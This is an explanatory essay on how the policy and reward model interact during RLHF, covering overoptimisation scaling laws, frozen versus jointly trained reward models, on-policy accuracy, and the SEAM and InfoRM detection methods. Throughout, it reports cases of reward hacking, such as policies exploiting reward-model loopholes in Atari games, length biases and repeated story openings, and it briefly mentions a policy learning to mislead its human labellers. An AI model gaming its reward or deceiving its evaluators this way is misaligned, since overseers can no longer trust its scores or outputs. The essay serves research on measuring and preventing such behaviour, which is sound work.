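# How the policy and the reward model change together during RLHF

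## What the two models are and what it means for them to co-evolve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers, and it involves two models. The policy, written π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it defines a probability for every possible response. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to give the higher number to the one people prefer. It stands in for human judges because training the policy requires far more judgements than people could supply.

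OpenAI set the standard recipe for RLHF in 2022 with InstructGPT and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, which he was still revising in September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

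### The training pipeline

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text from the web and train it further on prompts paired with good answers. Before this step, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer the question instead. InstructGPT used only about 10,000 examples for this.

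In the next step, people compare answers instead of writing them. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one, which creates a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, explains that people compare answers because good ones are expensive to write and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version.

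The reward model learns from these pairs. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for a response, and ≻ means "is preferred to". If y₁ outscores y₂ by 1, the formula gives σ(1) = 0.73, which predicts that people will choose y₁ 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

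A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. A higher average score under this month's reward model than under last month's therefore isn't by itself evidence of improvement. Comparing scores across reward models requires a common zero point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets one by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

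In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is an average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy π generates. π₀ is the reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. β is the penalty per nat. Developers include the penalty because the reward model imitates people's judgments imperfectly and is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data.

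Liu and colleagues write out the exact solution to this objective. The best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, about 22,000, even though the same gap means that people prefer the higher-scoring response only 73% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but this multiplication is why a small scoring error can change behaviour a lot. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through such errors instead of doing what people wanted.

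RLHF experiments use several methods to obtain high-scoring responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is similar, but it compares each response with a group of others to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate the expected score. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing a model's weights and training small added matrices, and it can be used for the policy or the reward model.

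Best-of-N also illustrates the size of a nat. Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N to calculate how far best-of-N moves the output distribution, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses moves it by about 5.9 nats.

### The loop between the two models

In one-round RLHF, developers collect preferences once, train one reward model and optimise one policy against it. Iterated RLHF repeats this cycle and is now common practice. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds.

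*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the procedure as an algorithm. In round k, the previous policy πₖ₋₁ generates two responses to each prompt, and a judge labels the pairs. Developers train a reward model Rₖ on the new pairs, with or without those from earlier rounds, and then optimise a policy πₖ against Rₖ. Repeating this produces a sequence of pairs, (π₁, R₁), (π₂, R₂) and so on, which is the system's trajectory. Asking whether the two models co-evolve means asking how the policies and reward models in this sequence are related.

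The policy and the reward model each affect how the other is trained. The reward model sets the direction of the policy's updates, since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy generates the responses on which the next reward model trains. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this two-way influence among the technical difficulties of RLHF. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls it dynamic coupling and includes it in its equations. There, the reward model is trained to minimise its average error over responses drawn from the current policy, so the best-fitting reward model changes when the policy does.

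In one-round RLHF, changes in the policy do not change the reward model. The starting policy π₀ wrote the responses R₁ trained on, but no reward model trains on responses from π₁. As the policy changes, the responses R₁ has to score differ more and more from those it trained on, which is called distribution shift.

Even in the full loop, the two models influence each other unequally. The reward model influences the policy at every training step, while the policy influences the reward model only between rounds, and only by determining which responses the judge compares. With fresh human labels, a person decides which response is better. Those labels are an anchor, a source of correctness that neither model can change, although Casper and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to mislead the people who write them. Methods that take the labels from one of the models lose some or all of that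 protection.

What carries over from one round to the next also matters. Wolf and colleagues start every reward model from the same checkpoint, and in one version of their procedure the policy also restarts from the fine-tuned model. In the simplest form of that version, no weights trained in one round carry over to the next, so round 2 inherits from round 1 only through the preference data.

### Four meanings of "co-evolve"

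Researchers use "co-evolution" to mean rather different things. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses it to mean that a policy and a second model, which writes rubrics (lists of grading criteria), each adapt to changes the other causes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses "co-adapting" in its title instead, and its method updates the reward model to follow shifts in the policy's output. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses "co-evolution" for a closed loop in which the reward model improves alongside the policy. *SPARK* (2025) applies the term to a single model that learns both to answer and to judge.

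These are mostly optimistic descriptions of what a design is meant to do. Gauthier and colleagues study a similar loop and find a failure in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data strengthens them. It helps to split "co-evolve" into four claims, any of which can be true while another is false.

The weakest sense of co-evolution is mutual dependence, where each model's updates depend on the other model. Suppose a company retrains its reward model every month on 100,000 old preference pairs and 200 new ones from the current policy. The new pairs change the reward model slightly, which in turn changes the policy, so the two models do depend on each other. But 200 pairs are too few to cover the policy's new style of answer, so the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses (its on-policy accuracy) falls from 75% to 55%, close to the 50%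 expected from guessing.

Tracking is the claim that this accuracy holds up as the policy changes. It does not require a loop. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on answers from thirty different language models, good and bad, and then freezes it. A policy trained against it goes from poor answers to decent ones, and the reward model ranks nine pairs in ten correctly throughout. The frozen reward model stays accurate because its training data already covered the kinds of answers the policy gives as it improves.

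Shared error means that a mistake or bias grows in both models together. Suppose labellers slightly prefer answers that sound confident. R₁ learns this preference, and training against it makes π₁ sound more confident. As the policy's answers become more alike in content, labellers choose between them on tone more often, so R₂ gives tone more weight. By the fourth round, the policy states guesses as facts and earns high scores for it. Yet the reward model has predicted the labellers' choices well in every round, so a test of tracking that used those same labels would not detect the error.

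An error can also begin in the reward model rather than with the labellers. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates become more common in the policy's responses, and therefore in the next batch of preference data, while underrated features drop out. Once the policy has stopped producing alternatives, labellers have little to compare the favoured feature against, so their feedback can hardly correct the error.

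The last claim is that the two models' weights, or their internal representations of a text, move in related directions during training. Mutual dependence, tracking and shared error are all visible in updates, scores and outputs, and they could hold without any such internal resemblance. The resemblance could also come from how the models were built. Developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, so the two are alike before the loop begins. In a unified system such as SPARK, they share weights by design. A convincing test would need to compare a pair of models trained in a loop with a similar pair trained apart.

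### Proxy rewards, gold rewards and simulated judges

Testing for tracking and shared error requires a measure of quality separate from the reward model under test. Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for this purpose. The effects are small, so each estimate takes many labels, and studying how quality changes during training takes many estimates.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a large reward model instead of human labellers. The experimenters used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The large model's score is the gold reward, and the small model's score is the proxy reward. The policy trains only on the proxy reward, while the experimenters compute the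 gold reward separately. This makes it easy to see over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues used the design to study iterated RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. Their gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. A simulated judge is especially useful here because it applies the same standard in every round. Human preferences drift, even within a long labelling session, and that drift would be hard to distinguish from a change in the models.

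But the simulated judge is not much like a person. The gold model of Gao and colleagues always labels the response it scores higher as better. In real preference data, annotators agree with each other and with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, according to figures cited by Casper and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also caution that reward models may resemble one another, which would make it easier for a proxy to imitate a gold model than to imitate people.

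More seriously, as they acknowledge, the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model defines what counts as correct. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the policy and the proxy can drift towards confidence together throughout the experiment, and the gold reward will go up. Simulated judges are therefore well suited to measuring whether a reward model keeps up with its policy, but not to catching a shared error that starts with the labels.

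## What happens when only the policy moves

In one-round RLHF, the reward model's weights stay fixed, so if it becomes worse at judging the policy's responses during training, it must be because those responses have changed. One-round RLHF is the baseline for measuring any benefit of retraining the reward model.

### Why the errors grow

Training a reward model reduces its errors only on the responses in its training data, which the starting policy wrote. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain strange response once in a million tries, and the reward model scores it 2 points too high. A test set of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 responses, so only about one in fifty such test sets would include the strange one. The reward model could therefore show almost no error in testing.

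Optimisation can make that response common. With β = 0.1, an extra 2 points multiplies the factor e^(r/β) in the ideal policy by e²⁰, about 485 million. If all other responses have equal scores, the optimised policy gives the strange response more than 99% of the time. Real training is slower, because the policy has to produce a response before reinforcement learning can make it more likely. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a simplified mathematical setting. A small average error on the starting distribution does not guarantee a good optimised policy, because the exponential magnifies errors wherever the predicted reward is high.

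Even if the reward model overrates and underrates responses equally often at the start, optimisation makes the overrated ones more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the model's errors increasingly inflate the policy's score.

This selection effect doesn't by itself make the policy worse. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals true quality plus independent random error. If both follow normal distributions with the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above average has a true quality only 1 point above average, on average. The score overstates the gain, but choosing higher scores still improves quality. A constant error is even less harmful. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge's fixed bias shifts its whole curve by the same amount, so the bias cannot make true quality fall while the score rises.

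Even when the reward model is fixed, its errors can change as the policy does. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where extra text helps, while its score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

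### A frozen reward model in Atari games

An experiment with video games shows how much a reward model's apparent quality can depend on the policy it was trained with. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine games without access to the score. The reward came instead from a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program labelled the clips according to the game's true score.

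The researchers normally trained the agent and the reward model together. The agent played, the program labelled clips of its latest play, and the reward model trained on all the clips labelled so far before the agent continued. For the frozen test, the researchers took the finished reward model from the most successful run of each game, fixed its weights and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

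The new agent did not do significantly better than the jointly trained agents in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. In those three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

These loopholes did not show up in the successful joint runs. When a jointly trained agent starts to exploit an error, clips of the exploit enter the next batch of comparisons and receive poor labels, and the reward model learns to stop rewarding it. This corrects the errors that the agent reaches, but others can remain without affecting its score. A new agent trained against the frozen reward model learns differently and may reach those remaining errors, and nobody labels its clips to correct them. A shortage of data on bad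 play is unlikely to explain the loopholes, because the reward model had also trained on clips from the first agent's clumsiest stages. To test a reward model separately from the policy it was trained with, researchers need to train a new policy against it.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. In joint training, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the score fell, especially with noisy labels, but only temporarily. The evidence is limited because six of the nine games showed no comparable collapse, and the published reward curves for the three failures each come from a single run. Loopholes may also yield unusually high reward in Atari, because the reward model scores every moment of play and an agent can collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly. An RLHF policy usually receives one score for a whole response.

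### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. They used either best-of-N or PPO to optimise GPT-3 policies against frozen proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed as optimisation became stronger. In the main experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty to limit how far it drifted.

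They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the size of the change, so d is roughly proportional to how far the policy has moved. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation cancels that gain.

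With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the best-of-N formula gives this curve:

| Responses sampled per prompt (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β). Past it, more sampling makes the chosen responses worse, and the best of 22,000 is no better than the best of 6. The proxy reward rises throughout. The last row is extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues went no further than N = 60,000. They chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at larger N, up to that limit.

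The experiment's averages hide irregular results on individual prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model also makes mistakes, and the curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

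For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 7.4 nats from the start, with a gold reward of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. A larger reward model has this kind of effect. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as the proxies grew, while the same α could be used for every size. They interpret the lower β as a sign that larger proxies are more robust to unfamiliar responses. The formula cannot be exact at the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried either predicted results far from the start less well or needed an extra constant.

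More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones clearly did. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

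They also tested the usual remedy, a KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would, but did not correct the reward model's errors. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Why more of the same data does not cure the error

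Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a large number of comparisons may not solve the problem if all of them come from the starting policy.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and that the reward model can only represent a straight-line relation between length and quality. The starting policy writes 50 to 150 words, and the line that best fits people's choices in that range slopes upwards. After optimisation the policy writes 400 to 600 words, where the best-fitting line slopes downwards. With another million comparisons between short answers, the reward model would estimate the upward slope more precisely but still rank the new answers backwards.

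The general argument has the same structure. Let L_π(θ) be the average prediction loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by policy π. Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest loss on the starting policy's pairs, and θ* those with the lowest loss on the current policy's pairs. By definition,

L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*)

With unlimited data from the starting policy, training reaches the loss of θ°. But the policy now needs θ*, and if the two differ, more of this data won't remove the remaining error. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't approach the right answer as the data grow. The error also affects the policy's updates, since they depend on the reward model's scores.

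The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit on both distributions, and enough data from the starting policy would identify it, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. This could take an impossible number of comparisons when the relevant responses are very rare. Ackermann and colleagues also assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it.

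These assumptions are reasonable for a theory of distribution shift, but the conclusion is limited. The inequality shows that the old fit can be worse on new responses, but not by how much, and a somewhat higher prediction loss doesn't necessarily turn a good policy into a bad one. The argument explains why a frozen reward model can keep failing despite abundant data. It doesn't show that this is the main cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, where larger proxies and more data both helped. The paper uses the argument to motivate reweighting the old comparisons towards the current policy's responses.

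A separate limit applies even to an ideal reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* considers a simplified problem in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The expected gain in true reward can then be no larger than

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can at best identify the finest of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Allowing more KL without collecting more comparisons eventually stops helping.

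Its experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern well. Each tenfold increase in data raised the peak gold reward by slightly less than the one before. The results still fit well when random noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fit about as well as the square root of the logarithm. The study used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

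### Over-optimisation in current models

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive the early rise of the curve in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They prove that for gentle optimisation of a fixed proxy, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A√KL + B · KL. A is proportional to the correlation between the proxy and human ratings, and B captures how that relation changes as higher-scoring items gain weight. When B is negative, this has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula. In tests on real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, including B made the predictions more accurate. The tests support only the beginning of the curve, not the later fall, because they stopped at a KL of 0.10 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats of choosing the better of two responses.

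The exact formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The formula fitted well, but so did the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-N.

The fall itself still appears in recent experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO over-optimised a frozen TinyLlama proxy, as judged by a gold model built from Llama 3 8B. This happened sooner when the proxy was less accurate. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found declines with Qwen3 models that write stories. Their generative reward models read two stories and write a verdict instead of giving each story a number. Throughout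 training, the current policy wrote new pairs of stories, a frozen judge chose the winners, and the policy learned from those choices through DPO.

Policy quality was measured with Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, here decided by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict raised the policy's rating to 803, but it then fell to 501. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which had no training on story preferences, had reached 542 by the same step. Across eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges ended an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 points for policies trained with judges that answered immediately.

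The reasoning judges were still more accurate on a fixed test of human-written stories. Accuracy on that test did not reliably predict how good a policy a judge would train, even between versions of the same judge. One version scored 79.2% and trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3%. Larger judges generally trained better policies, in line with the older results, and the gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked after fewer training steps. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, which was about KL divergence rather than steps. Raychev and colleagues' KL records were smoothed or incompletely documented, so their runs confirm the rise and fall but do not test the old formulas.

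Even the peak scores may be misleading. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. The gold model kept rewarding them, although few readers would want every story to open the same way. In two of the settings, a second judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training and found no clear difference.

A frozen reward does not always fail, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested one on tasks with answer keys. The reward was calibrated on answers from four other language models, then frozen and used to train Qwen3-1.7B. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the gap between the reward and the policy's true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded that accuracy. A right answer in these tasks stays right even if the policy's style changes, which may make answers easier to score than stories.

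*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a more mixed result using a frozen critic, a model that estimates whether an answer will turn out to be correct, as the source of reward. In the runs that stayed healthy, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. But every run that used the critic's continuous score as the reward declined later in training, as the policy exploited a remaining length bias. A critic can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones while scoring some lengths slightly higher, and the policy can gain reward by producing answers of those lengths without getting more of them right.

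## How to measure whether the reward model keeps up with the policy

### On-policy accuracy

On-policy accuracy is the most direct measure of whether the reward model keeps up with the policy. It is the share of response pairs from the current policy that the reward model ranks the same way as an outside judge. To measure it, researchers pause training at several points, sample two responses from the current policy for each prompt in a set, and ask the judge which is better.

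Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy in a form that fits any source of pairs:

acc(r) = P[sign(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = sign(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂))]

Reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of response pairs, mostly written by other models. During RLHF, however, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on a benchmark can differ from its accuracy during training.

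Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The policy generated the training pairs for some prompts, and the pairs for the other prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs.

| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
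| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who chose the reward model with the highest UltraFeedback score would pick the one that was worst at judging the policy's outputs. Training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The figures are all for the starting policy, so they show that the two accuracies differ but not how either changes during training.

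In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a benchmark score predicts the results of optimisation. In their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Where a reward model scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve it at all.

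Malik and colleagues had built those top-scoring reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but went through different post-training. Yet the benchmark had predicted results when the reward models only selected among responses from this same policy. One possible explanation is that PPO moves the policy much further than choosing the best of 16 responses does, into responses that these reward models score inaccurately. Malik and colleagues did not measure accuracy during training, which would have tested this. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from similar findings that developers have to evaluate a reward on the responses that the policy generates during optimisation.

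On-policy accuracy can fall even if the reward model hasn't gotten worse. As a policy improves, the two responses it gives to a prompt may become closer in quality. When their true scores differ by only 0.2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will pick the better response 55% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 55% of their labels. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.

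Raychev and colleagues used a gold model as an automatic judge, but could not attribute their results to distribution shift alone because the judge's preferences may also change with the kind of story it reads. Sample size also matters. A fall from 65% to 60% is a little over two standard errors with 1,000 pairs at each checkpoint, but chance could easily produce the same fall with 200 pairs, where it is about one standard error.

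Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, which reinforcement learning depends on. Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow however accurately the model ranks them. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales with the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum by 10. To confirm the effect, they shrank the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate, but for the length of their runs it improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate models.

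The same problem appeared in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, even though its frozen reward kept up with the policy. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were either all right or all wrong, and the reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. A reward model can therefore stop improving its policy even when it keeps up with it.

### SEAM and the levelling-off of RLHF

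Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, made an early attempt to measure how well a given policy and reward model fit together. Starting from LLaMA2-7B, they trained ten policies on up to 10,000 example answers and ten reward models on up to 100,000 preference pairs, all from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran PPO on each combination for 200 steps, and GPT-4 graded the final policies' answers from 1 to 10.

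Better starting policies and better reward models generally produced better policies after RLHF, but past a certain quality, improving either model separately no longer helped.

To find out why, Lu and colleagues first checked that both models could handle the prompts used for reinforcement learning. The policies answered them about as well as their usual test questions, and the reward models could tell good reference answers from worse ones. The problem appeared when a reward model judged the policies' own answers. The best and fifth-best policies each answered 1,000 prompts, and annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer without knowing its source. The best reward model disagreed with them on about 40% of the pairs. The paper's abstract puts the mismatch at 35%, but its detailed results support the higher figure, with match rates of 60.5%, 60.7% and 60.4% for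 the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2.

Lu and colleagues measured this mismatch before any reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that the reward model fell behind during training. Each pair also contained answers from two different policies, so the test differs slightly from on-policy accuracy. Some of the mismatch may reflect the usual disagreement among annotators. Still, it shows that a reward model can pass a test on reference answers and do poorly on a policy's own answers from the start.

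Lu and colleagues then removed the prompts that produced mismatches, and RLHF worked better. Since this required human labels, they designed an automatic score called SEAM to find such prompts:

SEAM(x) = Σᵢ π(yᵢ | x) · ε(yᵢ)

ε(yᵢ) = max(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y₀), 0)

Here y₀ is a good reference answer and each yᵢ is an answer known to be worse. The misjudgement ε is the number of points by which the reward model scores yᵢ above y₀, or zero if it ranks them correctly. SEAM multiplies each misjudgement by the probability that the policy generates yᵢ.

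Suppose the reference answer scores 1.0. Bad answer A scores 3.0 and the policy writes it 1% of the time, while bad answer B scores 1.5 and the policy writes it 20% of the time. Multiplying each bad answer's excess score over the reference by its probability gives 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02 for A and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, for a total of 0.12. B contributes five times as much as A, although the reward model's error on B is a quarter of the size. If reinforcement learning then raises the probability of A to 30%, A's contribution rises to 0.60 without any change in the reward model.

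Lu and colleagues computed SEAM differently from this definition. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the researchers replaced the probability with its logarithm divided by the answer's length. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, which makes SEAM negative, and the researchers treated the lowest scores as the worst. But a rare answer has a more negative logarithm than a common one. If A and B are equally long, A now counts about eleven times as much as B. As written, the computed score gives the most weight to misjudged answers that the policy is least likely to produce, which is the opposite of the definition's purpose.

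The score was still useful for selecting prompts. Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest scores improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the low-scoring prompts and used them to create extra training data for both models. This performed 4% better than doing the same with randomly chosen prompts, and about as well as creating extra data for every prompt.

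Lu and colleagues got the best results when GPT-4 wrote the bad answers. Answers borrowed from similar questions came second, and answers altered by software to fool the reward model came last. The researchers attribute the last result to the altered answers being so unnatural that the policy would hardly ever write them. The logarithm would have made the problem worse by giving those answers more weight.

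It is also unclear how much SEAM measures the relationship between a particular policy and reward model. When Lu and colleagues computed it for three pairs of policy and reward model, 64% to 72% of the lowest-scoring prompts were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so much of the score may reflect which prompts are hard to judge. SEAM also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so comparing it across rounds would require putting every reward model's scores on the same scale. Lu and colleagues did not test it while both models kept changing.

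### Finding hacked responses inside the reward model

Another approach is to examine how the reward model represents a response internally. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The model is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences in this list and to leave out other information about the response, a method known as an information bottleneck.

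Miao and colleagues first ran responses from the supervised fine-tuned model through InfoRM, which gave them a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For each later response, with internal representation s, they computed the Mahalanobis distance from that cloud:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If a feature usually varies by about 0.1, a change of 1 counts as a distance of 10. If it usually varies by 2, the same change counts as 0.5.

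GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off-target, repetitive or needlessly long. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses lay far outside the original cloud, while most normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to it. Miao and colleagues turned this into a running measure, the share of responses at a distance that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should reach. When a standard reward model provided the reward, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. A developer could use such a rise as a signal to stop training, without collecting new human labels.

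The method only works in InfoRM's compressed representation. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and within InfoRM, simpler distances failed to separate hacked responses from the others. The evidence also depends on GPT-4's list of typical hacks, so a subtler hack might go unnoticed in both the labels and the measure.

More fundamentally, the distance measures how unusual a response is, not how wrongly the reward model scores it. A policy could also leave the original cloud by learning a better way to answer. In iterated RLHF, retraining the reward model would change the representation, so researchers would have to recompute the cloud every round.

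### Testing how closely a policy follows its grader

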